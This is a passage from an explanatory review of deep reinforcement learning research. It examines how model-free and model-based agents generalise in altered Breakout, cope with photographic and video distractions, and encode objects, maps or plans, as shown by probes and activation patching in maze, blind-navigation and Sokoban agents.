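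Schema Networks won every comparison by more than one standard deviation, though only barely in juggling, where the better A3C agents were 17.41 points behind and their scores had a standard deviation of 17.39. The A3C scores varied widely from game to game. With the raised paddle, the image-only agents averaged less than one point with a standard deviation of 20. A standard deviation describes the spread of single games, and an average over many games can be much more reliable, but the paper doesn't give the number of test games. Two of the standard deviations, 17.44 and 5.02, each appear twice in the table for different agents or games, which may be a coincidence or a copying error.

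The missing A3C score for the standard game is a more serious gap, because without it nobody can work out how many points the agent lost because of the changes. In a blog post for general readers, *General Game Playing With Schema Networks* (2017), Vicarious described the agent's scores on the standard game as expert but gave no figure.

The same post does give full results for a version of Space Invaders. How much A3C's performance suffered there depended heavily on how the game was changed. A3C averaged 44.2 points in the original game, against 46.5 for the Schema Network, and 34.5 when the bunkers that shelter the player were 3% higher. With a single alien, it scored 6.94, slightly less than the 7.45 scored by an agent that moved at random. With two aliens, it did much better than random play (6.06 against 0.58). These results don't support the post's blanket statement that changes which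 seem minor to people leave trained models "confused and unable to recover".

Kansky and colleagues also tested Progressive Networks, an extension of A3C for transferring skills. After the first game, the method freezes the trained network and adds a fresh copy connected to it, so the copy can reuse the old features. After 100,000 frames of ordinary Breakout, these agents needed much more training to handle the middle wall, whereas the Schema Network needed none. This is the closest the paper comes to testing the features themselves. But the comparison doesn't include an agent that learned the middle-wall game from scratch, so it can't show whether the old features helped.

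### Bricks with negative points

Another experiment tested whether the agents had learned what causes a reward. During training, bricks of six colours earned a point and bricks of two colours lost one, with the negative bricks in random positions. In the test, all the negative bricks were on one side, so an agent that had learned the meaning of the colours should have aimed at the other side.

Image-only A3C averaged −3.80 ± 7.55, A3C with entities averaged 1.55 ± 6.41, and the Schema Network averaged 5.77 ± 4.30. The difference between the Schema Network and A3C with entities is smaller than one standard deviation. This was the only test for which the A3C agents had trained on varied layouts.

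The result also looks unstable, so this test is weak evidence about what A3C learned. An earlier draft by Kansky and colleagues has the same scores for the other altered games, but in this test it has image-only A3C at 5.95, almost as high as the Schema Network at 6.34, and A3C with entities at −1.75. By those scores, the object channels made A3C worse. The Schema Networks in the draft had trained on half as many frames and a smaller board, but that doesn't explain why the two kinds of A3C agent swapped rank between versions. Both versions of the text also describe A3C's average as near zero, which doesn't fit the draft's 5.95.

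### Did A3C fail to see the objects?

Kansky and colleagues assumed a vision system that detects and tracks entities, and gave its output to the Schema Networks. Because the networks never had to find objects in pixels, the experiments can't show that a model-based agent learns to perceive objects better than a model-free one. The fairer comparison is with the A3C agents that also received object labels.

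Those labels closed about a quarter of the gap to the Schema Network with the raised paddle and over half of it in juggling, but made almost no difference with the middle wall or the random target. Returning the balls is enough to do well at juggling and is most of the task with the raised paddle, while the middle wall and the random target also require aim. So the labels may have helped A3C keep track of the ball and paddle without helping it plan a shot, though the scores vary too much to be sure.

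According to the paper, the results suggest that entity inputs can improve both the training and the generalisation of agents like A3C, but in the blog post Vicarious called the improvement in generalisation minor. Even when its inputs labelled which pixels were ball, brick and paddle, A3C did far worse than the Schema Network. Its main difficulty was therefore probably learning how the objects behave, or using that knowledge, rather than telling the objects apart.

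Even with perfect labels, the A3C agents might have failed to represent the paddle's new position properly, because a network must still work out positions and relations from labelled pixels. When the paddle moves up, its labels move to rows where they never appeared in training. A typical A3C network feeds its image layers into a fully connected layer, which has separate weights for separate parts of the screen, so the weights for those rows would not have been trained on a paddle. The Schema Network avoids this problem because its rules use relative positions.

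The agents might instead have represented the game's high-level state well and still played badly. Kansky and colleagues point out that the new layouts require "different policies to achieve high scores", and they were not surprised that A3C's old policy no longer applied. An agent could encode the ball's exact position and keep hitting it into the new wall, because that shot used to reach the bricks. The raised paddle result is harder to explain this way, because moving under the ball still works there, although the ball arrives slightly sooner.

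The scores are compatible with either of these explanations. A probe for the paddle's position, trained on frames from the standard game and tested on frames with the raised paddle, could have helped to decide between them.

In *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021) argue more generally that improving generalisation without further assumptions is an underspecified goal, because a method that helps with some changes can hurt with others. The Schema Network's assumptions fit games in which the layout changes but the rules stay the same. Kansky and colleagues mention in their draft that the network needed additional training for a Breakout variation with moving obstacles, because the dynamics were new. The published paper omits this remark, although the public release includes the game.

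### Short training, selected runs and a predictable game

A3C had only 200,000 frames to learn from, very few by the standards of Atari research. Vicarious used its own simplified Breakout, which may take less time to learn, but the A3C agents did not learn it reliably. The main table averages scores from the best two of five A3C training runs and from all five Schema Network runs. This selection favours A3C, so it can't explain the Schema Network's lead. It also suggests that some of the A3C runs went badly, and better-trained agents might have transferred better.

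A later experiment on Breakout suggests that longer training alone would not have been enough. Gamrian and Goldberg (2018), in *Transfer Learning for Related Reinforcement Learning Tasks via Image-to-Image Translation*, trained an A3C agent for 43 million frames, over 200 times as many, until it scored 302 points. When they added harmless decorations, such as a rectangle, green lines or diagonal stripes in the background, the agent's score fell to between 0 and 3. Retraining it on the altered game took at least as long as starting from scratch.

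They also trained a separate network to redraw each altered frame as a frame of the original game. With these translated frames as input, the same agent scored between 300 and 362 without further training. So its policy was still good, and the trouble came from how the network responded to unfamiliar pixels. The object channels in the Vicarious experiment were meant to prevent this kind of perceptual failure. The two experiments don't contradict each other, because a wall in the middle of the screen changes which moves are right, while decorations don't. But they show that agents can fail in altered versions of the same game for different reasons.

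Other model-free agents have similar weaknesses. *Generalization and Regularization in DQN* (Farebrother, Machado and Bowling, 2018) found that DQN became overspecialised to the version of an Atari game it had trained on. But model-free agents can cope with some changes. *Toybox* (Tosch, Clary and colleagues, 2019) took a PPO agent that had trained on Breakout for 50 million steps and tested it by launching the ball at 72 angles. The agent handled most of them well, including angles it may never have met in training, though with a vertical launch it sometimes bounced the ball straight up and down without making progress.

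The same agent did poorly at a test of aim. The researchers removed all but one brick from a column, so that a single hit would open a tunnel to the space above the wall, where the ball can bounce and destroy many bricks quickly. They repeated this for every brick. The agent mostly didn't aim for the remaining brick, and sent the ball to much the same places whatever the layout. This resembles the A3C scores, where object labels seemed to help with returning the ball but not with aiming it. An agent like this probably has some usable information about the ball, but it is less clear whether the bricks influence its choices.

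The games in the Vicarious paper were also deterministic: the same actions always lead to the same result. This suits the schema-learning algorithm, which can't handle contradictory examples. Vicarious defended the choice by arguing that researchers add randomness to Atari games to catch agents that memorise, and that Schema Networks don't memorise. That may be true of Schema Networks, but it doesn't address the effect on A3C. Randomness exposes an agent to a wider range of situations in training, which encourages it to learn something general.

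In *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Witty, Lee and colleagues (2018) tested a version of DQN in Amidar, a maze game. Agents trained for longer coped slightly less well with small changes to the game. Starting every training game with 50 random actions almost doubled the agents' reward in altered games. Some of A3C's weakness in the Vicarious tests may therefore come from training on one predictable layout rather than from being model-free.

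A3C failed to extrapolate in the Schema Network experiments even though it also had object labels. Witty and colleagues therefore overstate the role of representation when they cite the Schema Network as proof that reinforcement learning can extrapolate well with an appropriate one. The Schema Network also differed from A3C in its training objective, architecture and use of planning, so the experiments can't show which difference mattered.

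### Replications and later work on schemas

Gorodetskiy, Shlychkova and Panov (2020), an independent team in Moscow, rebuilt and extended the method in *Delta Schema Network in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*. Their schemas predict only what changes between frames, and their agent was again given the type of object each pixel belongs to. The agent learned Breakout with one ball and scored about as well with two, without further training, which supports the original finding that schemas transfer. The study adds nothing about model-free agents, because the team compared their agent with DQN only on learning speed, using a single DQN run, and never tested DQN with two balls.

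The Moscow team also reported two weaknesses. After the agent had cleared some of the bricks, it sometimes stopped making progress because the next reward was too far ahead for the planner to find. Some learned schemas also included an action unrelated to the effect because the two had coincided by chance during training, and the planner needed an extra procedure to work around these schemas. Kansky and colleagues presented Schema Networks as learning the causes of events, but the learning algorithm only looks for conditions that predict without false alarms, so it can treat a coincidence as a cause if the data never distinguish the two.

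Two members of the Vicarious group, Miguel Lázaro-Gredilla and Dileep George, later worked on another kind of schema at Google DeepMind. *Graph schemas as abstractions for transfer learning, inference, and planning* (2023), by Guntupalli, Raju and colleagues, uses "schema" to mean a learned map that records how places connect but not what they look like. An agent in a new room keeps the map and relearns only the appearance of each place.

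This method starts from images, with no list of objects. The agent sorts its views of a simulated 3D room into clusters and learns the map from the sequence of clusters and actions. In rooms with familiar layouts but new colours and lighting, it usually identified the right map within 1,000 steps, compared with about 50,000 to learn one from scratch. This removes the need for a ready-made vision system when navigating fixed rooms, but not when dealing with moving objects such as a ball. The agent also needs some experience of each new room, so this is not zero-shot transfer in the sense used in the Breakout tests.

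*RoleWorld* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites Schema Networks as an early example of models built from rules about objects, and describes a system in which a large language model writes such rules. The rules refer to roles, so the agent can keep a rule and revise which object fills a role, for instance in a world where stone yields diamonds. Like Schema Networks, the system doesn't learn to find objects in pixels, because the agent receives the nearby objects and their coordinates as text.

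## What did the natural-image and natural-video tasks show?

Kansky and colleagues tried to make perception easier for A3C by labelling the objects on the screen. Zhang and colleagues instead built new, visually harder tasks from photographs and video. They considered the usual benchmarks too simple, since the code of some Atari games takes up less than 100 kilobytes. Model-free agents did badly on many of the new tasks.

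The group tested three model-free algorithms, PPO, A2C and ACKTR, on all the new tasks, and a fourth, DQN, on the Atari ones. A2C is a close relative of A3C, and ACKTR is a version of A2C that controls more carefully how far each update moves the policy.

### Naming and finding things in photographs

In the naming task, a mask hides all of a picture except a small window. At each step the agent moves the window up, down, left or right, which uncovers more of the picture, and guesses what the picture shows. The agent loses 0.1 points for each wrong guess, and the episode ends when it guesses correctly or after 20 steps. The pictures come from MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR10 (small colour photographs in ten classes) and CIFAR100 (similar photographs in 100 classes). The agents trained on one set of pictures and were tested on another.

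With a small network of three convolutional layers, PPO and ACKTR earned an average reward close to 1 on MNIST, so they usually named the digit within a few steps. They did worse on CIFAR10 and CIFAR100, and A2C did worst on all three datasets. As the paper notes, CIFAR is also harder than MNIST for networks that learn from labels.

These rewards are only a loose measure of what the agents could recognise. The paper doesn't state the reward for a right guess, but an average close to 1 implies that it is 1 point. If so, an agent that ignored the picture and named the ten CIFAR10 classes in turn would average 0.55. With 100 classes, the same strategy would guess right in only one episode out of five and average about −1.6. Some of the drop from CIFAR10 to CIFAR100 therefore comes from the scoring. The scoring may also explain some of PPO's improvement on CIFAR10 when episodes were shorter,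 because an agent that never guesses right loses 1 point in ten steps but 4 points in forty.

Zhang and colleagues then replaced the small network with ResNet-18, an 18-layer network that classifies photographs well when trained on labels. It has roughly a hundred times as many weights as the small CIFAR10 network. PPO did about as well as before on MNIST and CIFAR10, while ACKTR and A2C did far worse, and no algorithm did well on CIFAR100. A lack of network capacity is therefore unlikely to explain the poor scores. But a larger network may need different training settings, so the comparison doesn't show that one can't learn from reward.

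The finding task uses street scenes from the Cityscapes dataset. The agent starts in the centre of a 256-by-256-pixel image, receives the name of a class of object, and has 200 steps to move its window onto an object of that class. It earns 1 point on arrival and nothing before. A2C and ACKTR succeeded at most 40% of the time, and PPO failed to learn the task. ResNet-18 again made the results slightly worse. Some of the successes may not have required recognising the object, since some classes, such as road, fill much of a street scene and are easy to reach by accident.

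### Driving videos behind Atari games

For the third family of tasks, the group took 16 Atari games, mostly with black backgrounds, and replaced the black pixels with frames from videos of moving cars. The agents received four greyscale frames at a time, each shrunk to 84 by 84 pixels.

With video backgrounds, the agents failed completely in some games, while in others their scores fell only a little. In four games the group also tried a background of random noise, with new values for every pixel in every frame. Agents usually scored highest with a black background, lower with noise and lowest with video. In the maze game Amidar, noise hardly affected PPO and ACKTR, but video cut their scores drastically. In Beam Rider, a shooting game, no algorithm learned a good policy with either noise or video.

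Video may have done more harm than independent pixel noise because convolutional layers add up neighbouring pixels, which partly cancels the noise out. Driving videos contain edges and moving shapes, which are easier to confuse with objects in the game. A ball or missile a few pixels wide might also be hard to see against a grey street.

The training and test backgrounds came from the same 840 videos, so the low scores show that the agents had difficulty learning with a busy background, not that competent agents fail when the background is new. The exact scores also depended on the software, as two public implementations of the same algorithms gave very different results. The group could not reproduce all the published scores even for the ordinary games.

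### Learning to move without seeing

Zhang and colleagues ran a similar test in MuJoCo, a physics simulator in which agents learn to move simulated bodies such as a one-legged hopper or a running "half cheetah". Agents usually receive the positions and speeds of the joints as numbers, but in this test they received camera images in which driving videos replaced the floor.

The videos made surprisingly little difference. The group suspected that the agents were ignoring the images, so it replaced every image with pure noise, which contained no information about the body. PPO and A2C still learned policies as good as the ones they had learned from real images. The networks in the paper have no memory, so with only noise as input they could do no better than draw their actions from one fixed distribution, whatever the body was doing. Engineers call this open-loop control, meaning control that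 ignores its results.

If an agent earns the same reward without seeing, the reward gives it no incentive to encode the position of its legs. A probe's failure to find that position in such an agent would therefore be weak evidence about what model-free training can do when the task requires sight.

Knowing the state could still help an agent move, despite the result of the noise test. Zhang and colleagues suspected that their agents had settled into a local optimum, a policy that small changes can't improve although better ones exist. Results from a related set of tasks, the DeepMind Control Suite, make this plausible. In *Improving Sample Efficiency in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning from Images*, Yarats, Zhang and colleagues (2019) used SAC (soft actor-critic), another standard model-free algorithm, to train agents either on joint positions and speeds or on images. On a walking task,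 SAC scored 974 with joint positions and speeds and 33 with images. On a running task, it scored 836 and 366. An agent that knew the state could earn much more reward, but SAC had trouble extracting the state from pixels.

Zhang and colleagues thought that open-loop control might also explain why video did little harm in some Atari games. They did not report a pure-noise test on those games, so this is a guess.

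### Do the scores show a failure of visual comprehension?

Zhang and colleagues concluded that the agents had not learned visual comprehension. This reasonably describes the worst cases, but low reward can have other causes. An encoder might represent the right object while the rest of the network fails to learn how to act on it, or the agent might find the reward too rarely to learn much from it.

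PPO's results suggest that such causes matter. It was among the best algorithms at naming pictures and the worst at finding objects in them. If PPO couldn't learn to interpret images, it should have done badly at both. One difference is that the naming task gives feedback after every guess, while the finding task gives none until the agent reaches the object.

The MNIST result even contradicts a strong version of the conclusion. PPO and ACKTR learned from reward alone to identify handwritten digits they had not seen in training. This required their networks to extract the digit's identity from the image, which is a simple kind of visual comprehension.

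The experiments included no model-based agents, so they don't show that the difficulty is specific to model-free ones. Later researchers tested model-based agents and found that some cope worse with distracting backgrounds.

### Adding a loss for redrawing the image

Yarats and colleagues, who included two of the three authors of the 2018 paper, tried to help SAC with an auxiliary loss. Their agent, SAC+AE, has an extra network called a decoder, which tries to redraw the current image from the features. Writing o for the image, z for the features and θ for the decoder's weights, the extra loss is

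−log p(o | z) + λ₁‖z‖² + λ₂‖θ‖²

The first term is large when the redrawn image differs from the original. The other two keep the features and weights small.

Earlier attempts to combine redrawing with this kind of algorithm were often unstable. Yarats and colleagues traced the instability to the randomness that the usual autoencoder adds to the features, and to policy training, which kept changing the encoder that the value estimates also depended on. They removed the randomness and let only the value and redrawing losses train the encoder. The resulting agent matched leading model-based methods on six tasks.

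SAC+AE is still model-free in the narrow sense that the 2019 claim requires, since it is trained to reconstruct the current image, not to predict future ones. Yarats and colleagues compared it with PlaNet and SLAC, which are trained to predict, on tasks with coloured balls bouncing in the background. SAC+AE performed well, while the other two did drastically worse. The researchers' explanation is that predicting a noisy scene is much harder than compressing it.

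They also trained SAC+AE and ordinary SAC on the running task with a plain background, then used linear probes to predict the body's 17 positions and speeds from each agent's features. These values were easy to recover from SAC+AE's features but much harder to recover from those of ordinary SAC, which was trained on reward alone.

This is better evidence for the 2019 claim than any of the reward scores in the 2018 paper. It agrees with the Atari probe results in a very different task and shows that an agent can encode readable state without learning a model. But it comes from one task and has no random encoder for comparison. The SAC agent was also much worse at running, so its features may reflect unsuccessful training more than reward training in general.

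### Features that ignore the background

When the background is a video of traffic, an encoder trained to reconstruct the image has to use much of its capacity on cars that are irrelevant to the task, because the loss counts every pixel. *Learning Action-based Representations Using Invariance* (2024) illustrates this problem with a small agent moving among obstacles over a photorealistic background. The features of an encoder trained to reconstruct the image captured little about the agent and were similar for frames with similar backgrounds. Plain reinforcement learning also performed poorly on this task.

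Zhang, McAllister and colleagues (2020) proposed Deep Bisimulation for Control (DBC), a method with no decoder, in *Learning Invariant Representations for Reinforcement Learning without Reconstruction*. Bisimulation is a state abstraction that groups two states if every action brings the same reward in both and leads to the same groups of states. Two states that show a walker in the same pose in front of different videos belong to the same group, because the video affects neither the reward nor how the walker moves next.

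Exact groups are impractical when states vary continuously, so DBC uses distances. For two moments i and j, it trains the encoder to minimise

( ‖z_i − z_j‖₁ − |r_i − r_j| − γ W₂(P_i, P_j) )²

where z is the features, r the reward, P the predicted distribution of the next features, and W₂ a measure of how far apart two distributions are. The loss is zero when the distance between two feature vectors equals the difference in reward plus the discounted difference in what comes next. Two frames that differ only in background should end up with the same features.

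DBC substantially outperformed the methods it was compared with when natural videos played behind the body. Agents trained with moving balls in the background also transferred to natural video without further training, which the 2018 Atari experiments had not tested. In a driving simulator with realistic images, DBC travelled 179 metres on average, against 123 for SAC trained on reward alone, though the researchers said SAC did surprisingly well.

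Whether DBC is model-free depends on the definition. It chooses actions with SAC and uses its learned dynamics model only to train the encoder, so it is model-free by Echchahed and Castro's definition. By Yarats and colleagues' definition it is model-based, because it trains a dynamics model. It also isn't model-free in the narrow sense, so its features can't be used to test the 2019 claim.

### How well did these results hold up?

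DBC did poorly in later comparisons. *Understanding Behavioral Metric Learning* (Luo, Ni and colleagues, 2025) tested seven methods on 14 image-based tasks with six kinds of background, and DBC consistently came last. SAC, trained on reward alone, was a strong baseline. For SAC, the tasks were little harder with grey video backgrounds, like those in the DBC experiments, than with a plain background.

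This result also limits what we can infer from the 2018 Atari scores, because it shows that reward alone can train an encoder to cope with at least some natural video. The conditions were easier in one respect, since a walking body takes up much more of the image than a missile in an Atari game. Luo and colleagues also found that random noise was the hardest background, whereas video was usually harder than noise in the Atari games, so video doesn't seem to be more harmful than noise in general.

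The study measured the features as well as the reward. For each frame, the researchers made versions with the same body pose and a different background, and computed the average distance between their features (Pos). They compared this with the average distance between the features of randomly chosen frames (Neg):

denoising factor = (Neg − Pos) / (Neg + Pos)

A value of 1 means that changing the background doesn't affect the features, and a value of 0 means that it changes them as much as picking another frame does. This measures whether an encoder ignores the background, but not whether a probe could read the position of the legs from its features.

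In a separate test on six tasks with numerical inputs, the researchers trained encoders with each loss in isolation. Losses based on bisimulation-like distances filtered out some noise, but training the encoder to predict its own features at the next step worked better. Adding a distance loss to this prediction loss generally did not help. Some of the success of bisimulation methods may therefore come from the prediction that usually accompanies them. MICo was an exception among the image tasks, because it did especially well with colour videos although it compares states without learning to predict the next one.

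A further test used videos the agents had not seen in training. SAC remained competitive and lost little performance on new grey videos. New colour videos were generally considerably harder for the methods, and all of them struggled with new still images. Training on a single still image gives an agent little variety to learn from.

Model-free agents did worse on a harder benchmark. In *The Distracting Control Suite*, Stone, Ramirez and colleagues (2021) added three distractions to six control tasks: background videos, changing colours and a moving camera. The best model-free agents, which trained on randomly cropped images, averaged more than 800 points without distractions. With mild versions of all three, the best average was 343. At the next level of difficulty it was 103, barely more than a "blind" agent scored with its camera pointed away from the scene.

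In the mild version, background video alone left the two best agents with 75% and 87% of their normal scores, and was not the main problem. Combining the distractions did more damage than their separate effects would predict. Agents coped less well with new backgrounds. When Stone and colleagues trained agents on plain scenes and then blended in a video, the best agents lost half their score before the video made up a tenth of the blend. Training on more videos helped with unseen ones at first, but the benefit levelled off.

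SAC without random cropping averaged only 265 points, even when there were no distractions. Training length may explain much of the contrast with the 2025 study, because Stone and colleagues stopped after 500,000 steps, while Luo and colleagues continued for about 2 million. The apparent failure of reward-trained agents to encode relevant state may therefore be partly due to slow learning.

### The best agents of 2026

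The best results on the Distracting Control Suite now come from agents that learn a model without reconstructing the image. *Distractor-Robust Reinforcement Learning via Variational Bisimulation* (Freed, Singh and colleagues, 2026) presents VIBES, which trains its encoder to keep what it needs to predict rewards and its own next features. A second network predicts the same next features from the full history. If its predictions are better, the encoder has discarded useful information and the loss increases. The scores below are averages over the six tasks at the mild distraction level, with background videos that the agents had not seen in training.

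| Agent | Training besides reward | Trained to predict what comes next? | Mean score |
|---|---|---|---|
| VIBES | Predict rewards and its own next features | Yes | 701 |
| HRSSM | Match bisimulation distances in a learned model | Yes | 599 |
| CoRe | Recognise the next frame among others | Yes | 586 |
| CURL | Match two crops of the same frames | No | 391 |
| QT-Opt with random crops | None | No | 343 |
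| DreamerV3 | Redraw frames and predict its own next features | Yes | 277 |
| SAC with random crops | None | No | 270 |
| DBC | Match bisimulation distances | Yes | 68 |

Only CURL, QT-Opt and SAC are model-free in the narrow sense. CURL (Srinivas, Laskin and Abbeel, 2020) adds a loss that trains the encoder to give similar features to two random crops of the same frames and different features to other frames. It scores little more than half as much as VIBES but well above DreamerV3, a strong model-based agent that reconstructs its input, so learning a model is clearly not enough to cope with distractions.

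The averages also hide large differences between tasks. CURL beat VIBES at walking, by 678 to 574. It fell furthest behind VIBES at catching a ball in a cup (102 to 844) and reaching for a target (253 to 930), the two tasks that most obviously depend on an object separate from the body. Freed and colleagues suggest that many methods focus on what the agent's actions influence, and so neglect a target that its actions can't move. However, QT-Opt, which used no auxiliary loss, did better than CURL on both tasks, so not all model-free agents share this weakness.

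Li (2026), in *Contrastive World Models*, isolated the effect of redrawing by changing only how the encoder learned. With colour video in the background, the original Dreamer, which redraws its input, made little progress on three tasks. The same agent learned all three when its encoder instead had to recognise patches of future frames, much as ST-DIM does. The experiment had only three runs per task, but it again points to a cause other than the lack of a model. *StarWM* (2026) warns that such methods could learn to encode a smoothly moving background, since it too is predictable from one frame to the next.

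An agent can perform well even when the background dominates its features. Freed and colleagues also trained VIBES and a version of DreamerV3 with about three times as many weights to control a robot arm in front of 88 indoor scenes. For each frame, they found the five frames from other episodes with the most similar features. On a cube-lifting task, 41% of these neighbours shared the original frame's background for DreamerV3, compared with 8% for VIBES and about 1% expected by chance. Yet DreamerV3 scored 607 and VIBES 562, a difference that was not statistically significant. DreamerV3's features must have carried enough information about the arm and the cube to support the task, even though the background had more influence on which frames had similar features.

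## Which model-free agents have been found to encode objects, maps or plans?

Most of the evidence so far consists of scores on probes or in games. Very little comes from changing an agent's internal activity and watching what it does next. Later researchers did this, or something close to it, with model-free agents that run through mazes, cross buildings without sight, or solve box-pushing puzzles. All three kinds of agent learned from reward alone and encoded information about objects, places or future moves.

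### A maze agent that tracks cheese

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) studies an agent that another group had trained with PPO to find cheese in a maze. At each step the agent receives a 64 by 64 pixel image and either moves one square or stays put. The image covers a grid 25 squares wide, so the cheese is only two or three pixels across, small like the balls and missiles in Atari games. Reaching the cheese earns 10 points and ends the episode. The network has 15 convolutional layers and 3.5 million weights, and it trained on 100,000 computer-generated mazes.

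During training, the cheese was always in the five-by-five block of squares at the top right. When the researchers put it elsewhere, the agent sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes headed for the top-right corner. In about 5,000 mazes with a "decision square", where the routes to the cheese and the corner separate, the agent reached the cheese 71.4% of the time. It was more likely to reach the cheese when the straight-line distance between the cheese and the decision square was short, even after the researchers controlled for path length.

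A convolutional layer about halfway through this network outputs 128 channels, each a 16 by 16 grid of activations laid out like the image. Mini and colleagues inspected the channels by eye and found 11 in which a patch of high activity tracks the cheese's position in the maze.

That alone would be weak evidence that training taught the network to track cheese. Convolutional layers preserve the layout of the image, and an untrained filter can easily respond to a distinctive colour, so a random network, which the paper does not examine, might have such channels too. Activation patching provides better evidence. The researchers ran the agent in one maze, replaced the activity of the 11 channels with their activity from another maze, and checked whether the agent's most likely action at the decision square changed. Over 200 mazes, it changed in 40% of cases when the cheese in the other maze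 was in a different place, and in 11% when it was in the same place.

Judging by the 11%, the channels also seem to carry a little information about things besides the cheese. The 40% should not be expected to reach 100%, because moving the cheese often leaves the best turn at a given square unchanged, and this agent sometimes ignores real cheese.

Mini and colleagues then tried a much smaller change, setting a single activation in one of the 11 channels to a high value, as if there were cheese at the matching place in the maze. The agent often went there and ignored the real cheese. The edit worked less well for squares far from the path to the top right corner, and it couldn't steer the agent to some squares at all. The researchers measured the effect as the geometric mean of the probabilities of the moves leading directly to a square. In mazes of 13 by 13 squares, this averaged 0.647 when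 they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11. Moving the real cheese had a stronger effect than either edit, so the network must also represent the cheese's location in other ways.

This agent therefore uses the position of an object it had to find in pixels. That object is the only thing in the maze that earns reward, and the study doesn't test whether the network tracks anything the agent could safely ignore.

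### Blind agents that remember buildings

In *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents*, Wijmans, Savva and colleagues (2023) asked whether an agent would build a map if nothing in its design encouraged one. Their agents had to reach a target in an unfamiliar building, given only its coordinates relative to the start. An agent could move forward 25 centimetres, turn by 10 degrees or stop. It sensed its own position and heading but had no camera or touch sensor. It earned reward for getting closer to the target and for stopping there.

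The network was an LSTM (long short-term memory), a common recurrent design that passes a set of numbers from one step to the next. Its memory held 3,072 numbers and started empty in each episode. The researchers trained the agents with a version of PPO for about two billion steps in 483 scanned indoor scenes and tested them in 18 others.

The blind agents reached the target 95.1% of the time. Their path efficiency was 62.9%, where 100% means taking the shortest path every time and a failed run counts as zero. An agent with a depth camera, trained on more buildings, reached the target 94.0% of the time with an efficiency of 83.0%. A simple rule that heads for the target and follows any wall in the way had an efficiency of only 46%, even when an oracle supplied the direction to turn at each wall.

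The agents almost never succeeded when they could use only the current observation, and their performance kept improving until their memory covered about 1,000 steps. A linear probe on the memory could tell with 98% accuracy whether the last action had caused a collision (guessing would give 50%). Ten of the memory's 3,072 numbers were enough for 96% accuracy. Since the agents had no collision sensor, the network must have learned to infer a collision when a step forward produced an unusual change in position.

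To look for maps, the researchers fed the agent's memory at the end of a journey to a separate decoder network. They had trained the decoder on journeys in other buildings, without changing the agent, to draw a floor plan of 96 by 96 cells showing where an agent could walk. The decoder made predictions only within 2.5 metres of the agent's path. The overlap between the predicted and true plans (the area common to both divided by the area covered by either) averaged 32.5%, compared with 12.5% for an untrained LSTM led along the same paths.

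The decoded maps are rough, with an overlap of a third, and part of that overlap came from what the decoder had learned about buildings. When an agent had walked along one wall, the decoder often drew a second wall parallel to it, as in a corridor. Wijmans and colleagues accept that the agent's memory was necessary but not sufficient to produce these maps. The decoder was also nonlinear, so the experiment shows that the memory contained information about the layout, but gives little evidence of how easy that information was to decode.

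Another experiment tested whether the memory helped with navigation. The researchers gave an agent's final memory to a second agent of the same design, which then had to make the same journey. The second agent had been trained with inherited memories of this kind. Its efficiency was 85.0%, compared with 62.9% for the first agent, and it did equally well on the return journey. The 22-point improvement exaggerates the value of the memory, because second agents that started with an empty memory, or with one from an untrained network, scored only 13 points lower than those given a trained agent's memory. One reason for the exaggeration is that the researchers left out the journeys that the first agent had failed to complete. A gain of 13 points is still large, and the comparison with the untrained network shows that it depended on the first agent's training.

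The memories were selective. Wijmans and colleagues trained further decoders to estimate where the agent had been up to 256 steps earlier. These made larger errors for places visited on a detour, meaning a stretch of path that looped back on itself. The second agents also tended to skip such detours. An agent trained on reward thus kept a usable record of the route to the target and a poorer record of the rest, so a probe for everything that had happened would have made its memory look worse than a probe for that route alone.

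### A recurrent network for Sokoban

In the puzzle game Sokoban, the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in a small walled grid. The player can't pull a box, so pushing one into a corner can make the puzzle unsolvable. In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) trained agents to play Sokoban with a network they called DRC (Deep Repeated ConvLSTM).

A ConvLSTM is an LSTM whose memory is a stack of grids, with one position for each square of the board. At every update, the new contents of a position depend on the old contents of that position and its neighbours, so information spreads across the board a little at a time. The standard version of DRC has three such layers and runs through all of them three times before each move. If f is one pass through the layers, i_t the encoded board and s_{t−1} the memory left over from the previous move, the new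 memory is

s_t = f(f(f(s_{t−1}, i_t), i_t), i_t)

The DRC network contains no simulator or search procedure. After a billion steps of training, it solved 99% of new levels, compared with 96% for a ResNet without memory, 92% for a plain convolutional network, 84% for I2A, an agent with a learned model of the game, and 74% for an ordinary LSTM. DRC agents also solved more levels when given extra time to compute before the first move. Guez and colleagues took this as a sign of planning, but they deliberately judged planning by behaviour and did not look for plans inside the network.

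Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether an agent playing on an 8-by-8 board computed its own future moves, which the board does not directly show. Instead of pixels, the agent received a code for each square that gave one of seven possible contents, such as a wall, a box or an empty target. Because it never had to find the boxes in an image, the study can't show whether a network can learn from reward to recognize objects. The agent trained on 900,000 levels and solved 97.3% of new ones.

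Bush and colleagues trained linear probes to predict two things about every square: the direction from which the agent would next step onto it, and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. For both, "never" was a fifth possible answer. Each probe received only the 32 numbers that a layer's memory held for that square. As a baseline, the researchers trained the same kind of probe on the raw board.

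The table shows F1 scores for the layer where each probe scored highest, averaged over the five possible answers. The second pair of columns is for probes that also took the eight surrounding squares as input.

| Prediction | Agent's memory, one square | Raw board, one square | Agent's memory, 3×3 squares | Raw board, 3×3 squares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where the agent will step | 0.86 | 0.23 | 0.90 | 0.46 |
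| Where it will push a box | 0.93 | 0.25 | 0.95 | 0.52 |

The first baseline is easy to beat because a single square of the raw board gives almost no information about where a box will go. The second baseline is more informative, but probes of the agent's memory still do far better. The probes are too simple to solve Sokoban themselves, so the network must have done most of the computation behind their predictions. But the comparison can't separate the effect of training from that of the architecture, because an untrained ConvLSTM would also mix information from neighbouring squares. The study has no untrained control like the random encoder in the Atari experiment. It does show that, across checkpoints from early training, the agent gained more from extra thinking time when its future moves were easier to decode from its memory.

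The result also depended on what the probes were trained to predict. Probes trained to predict the agent's action a given number of steps ahead did only slightly better using the agent's memory than using the raw board. The network stores its plan by place ("push the box right from here") rather than as an ordered list of actions.

### Making the agent take the long way round

To find out whether the agent used these plans, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a long route to the same result. The agent normally takes the short one. They then added a probe's own direction to the memory at certain squares,

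g′ = g + w

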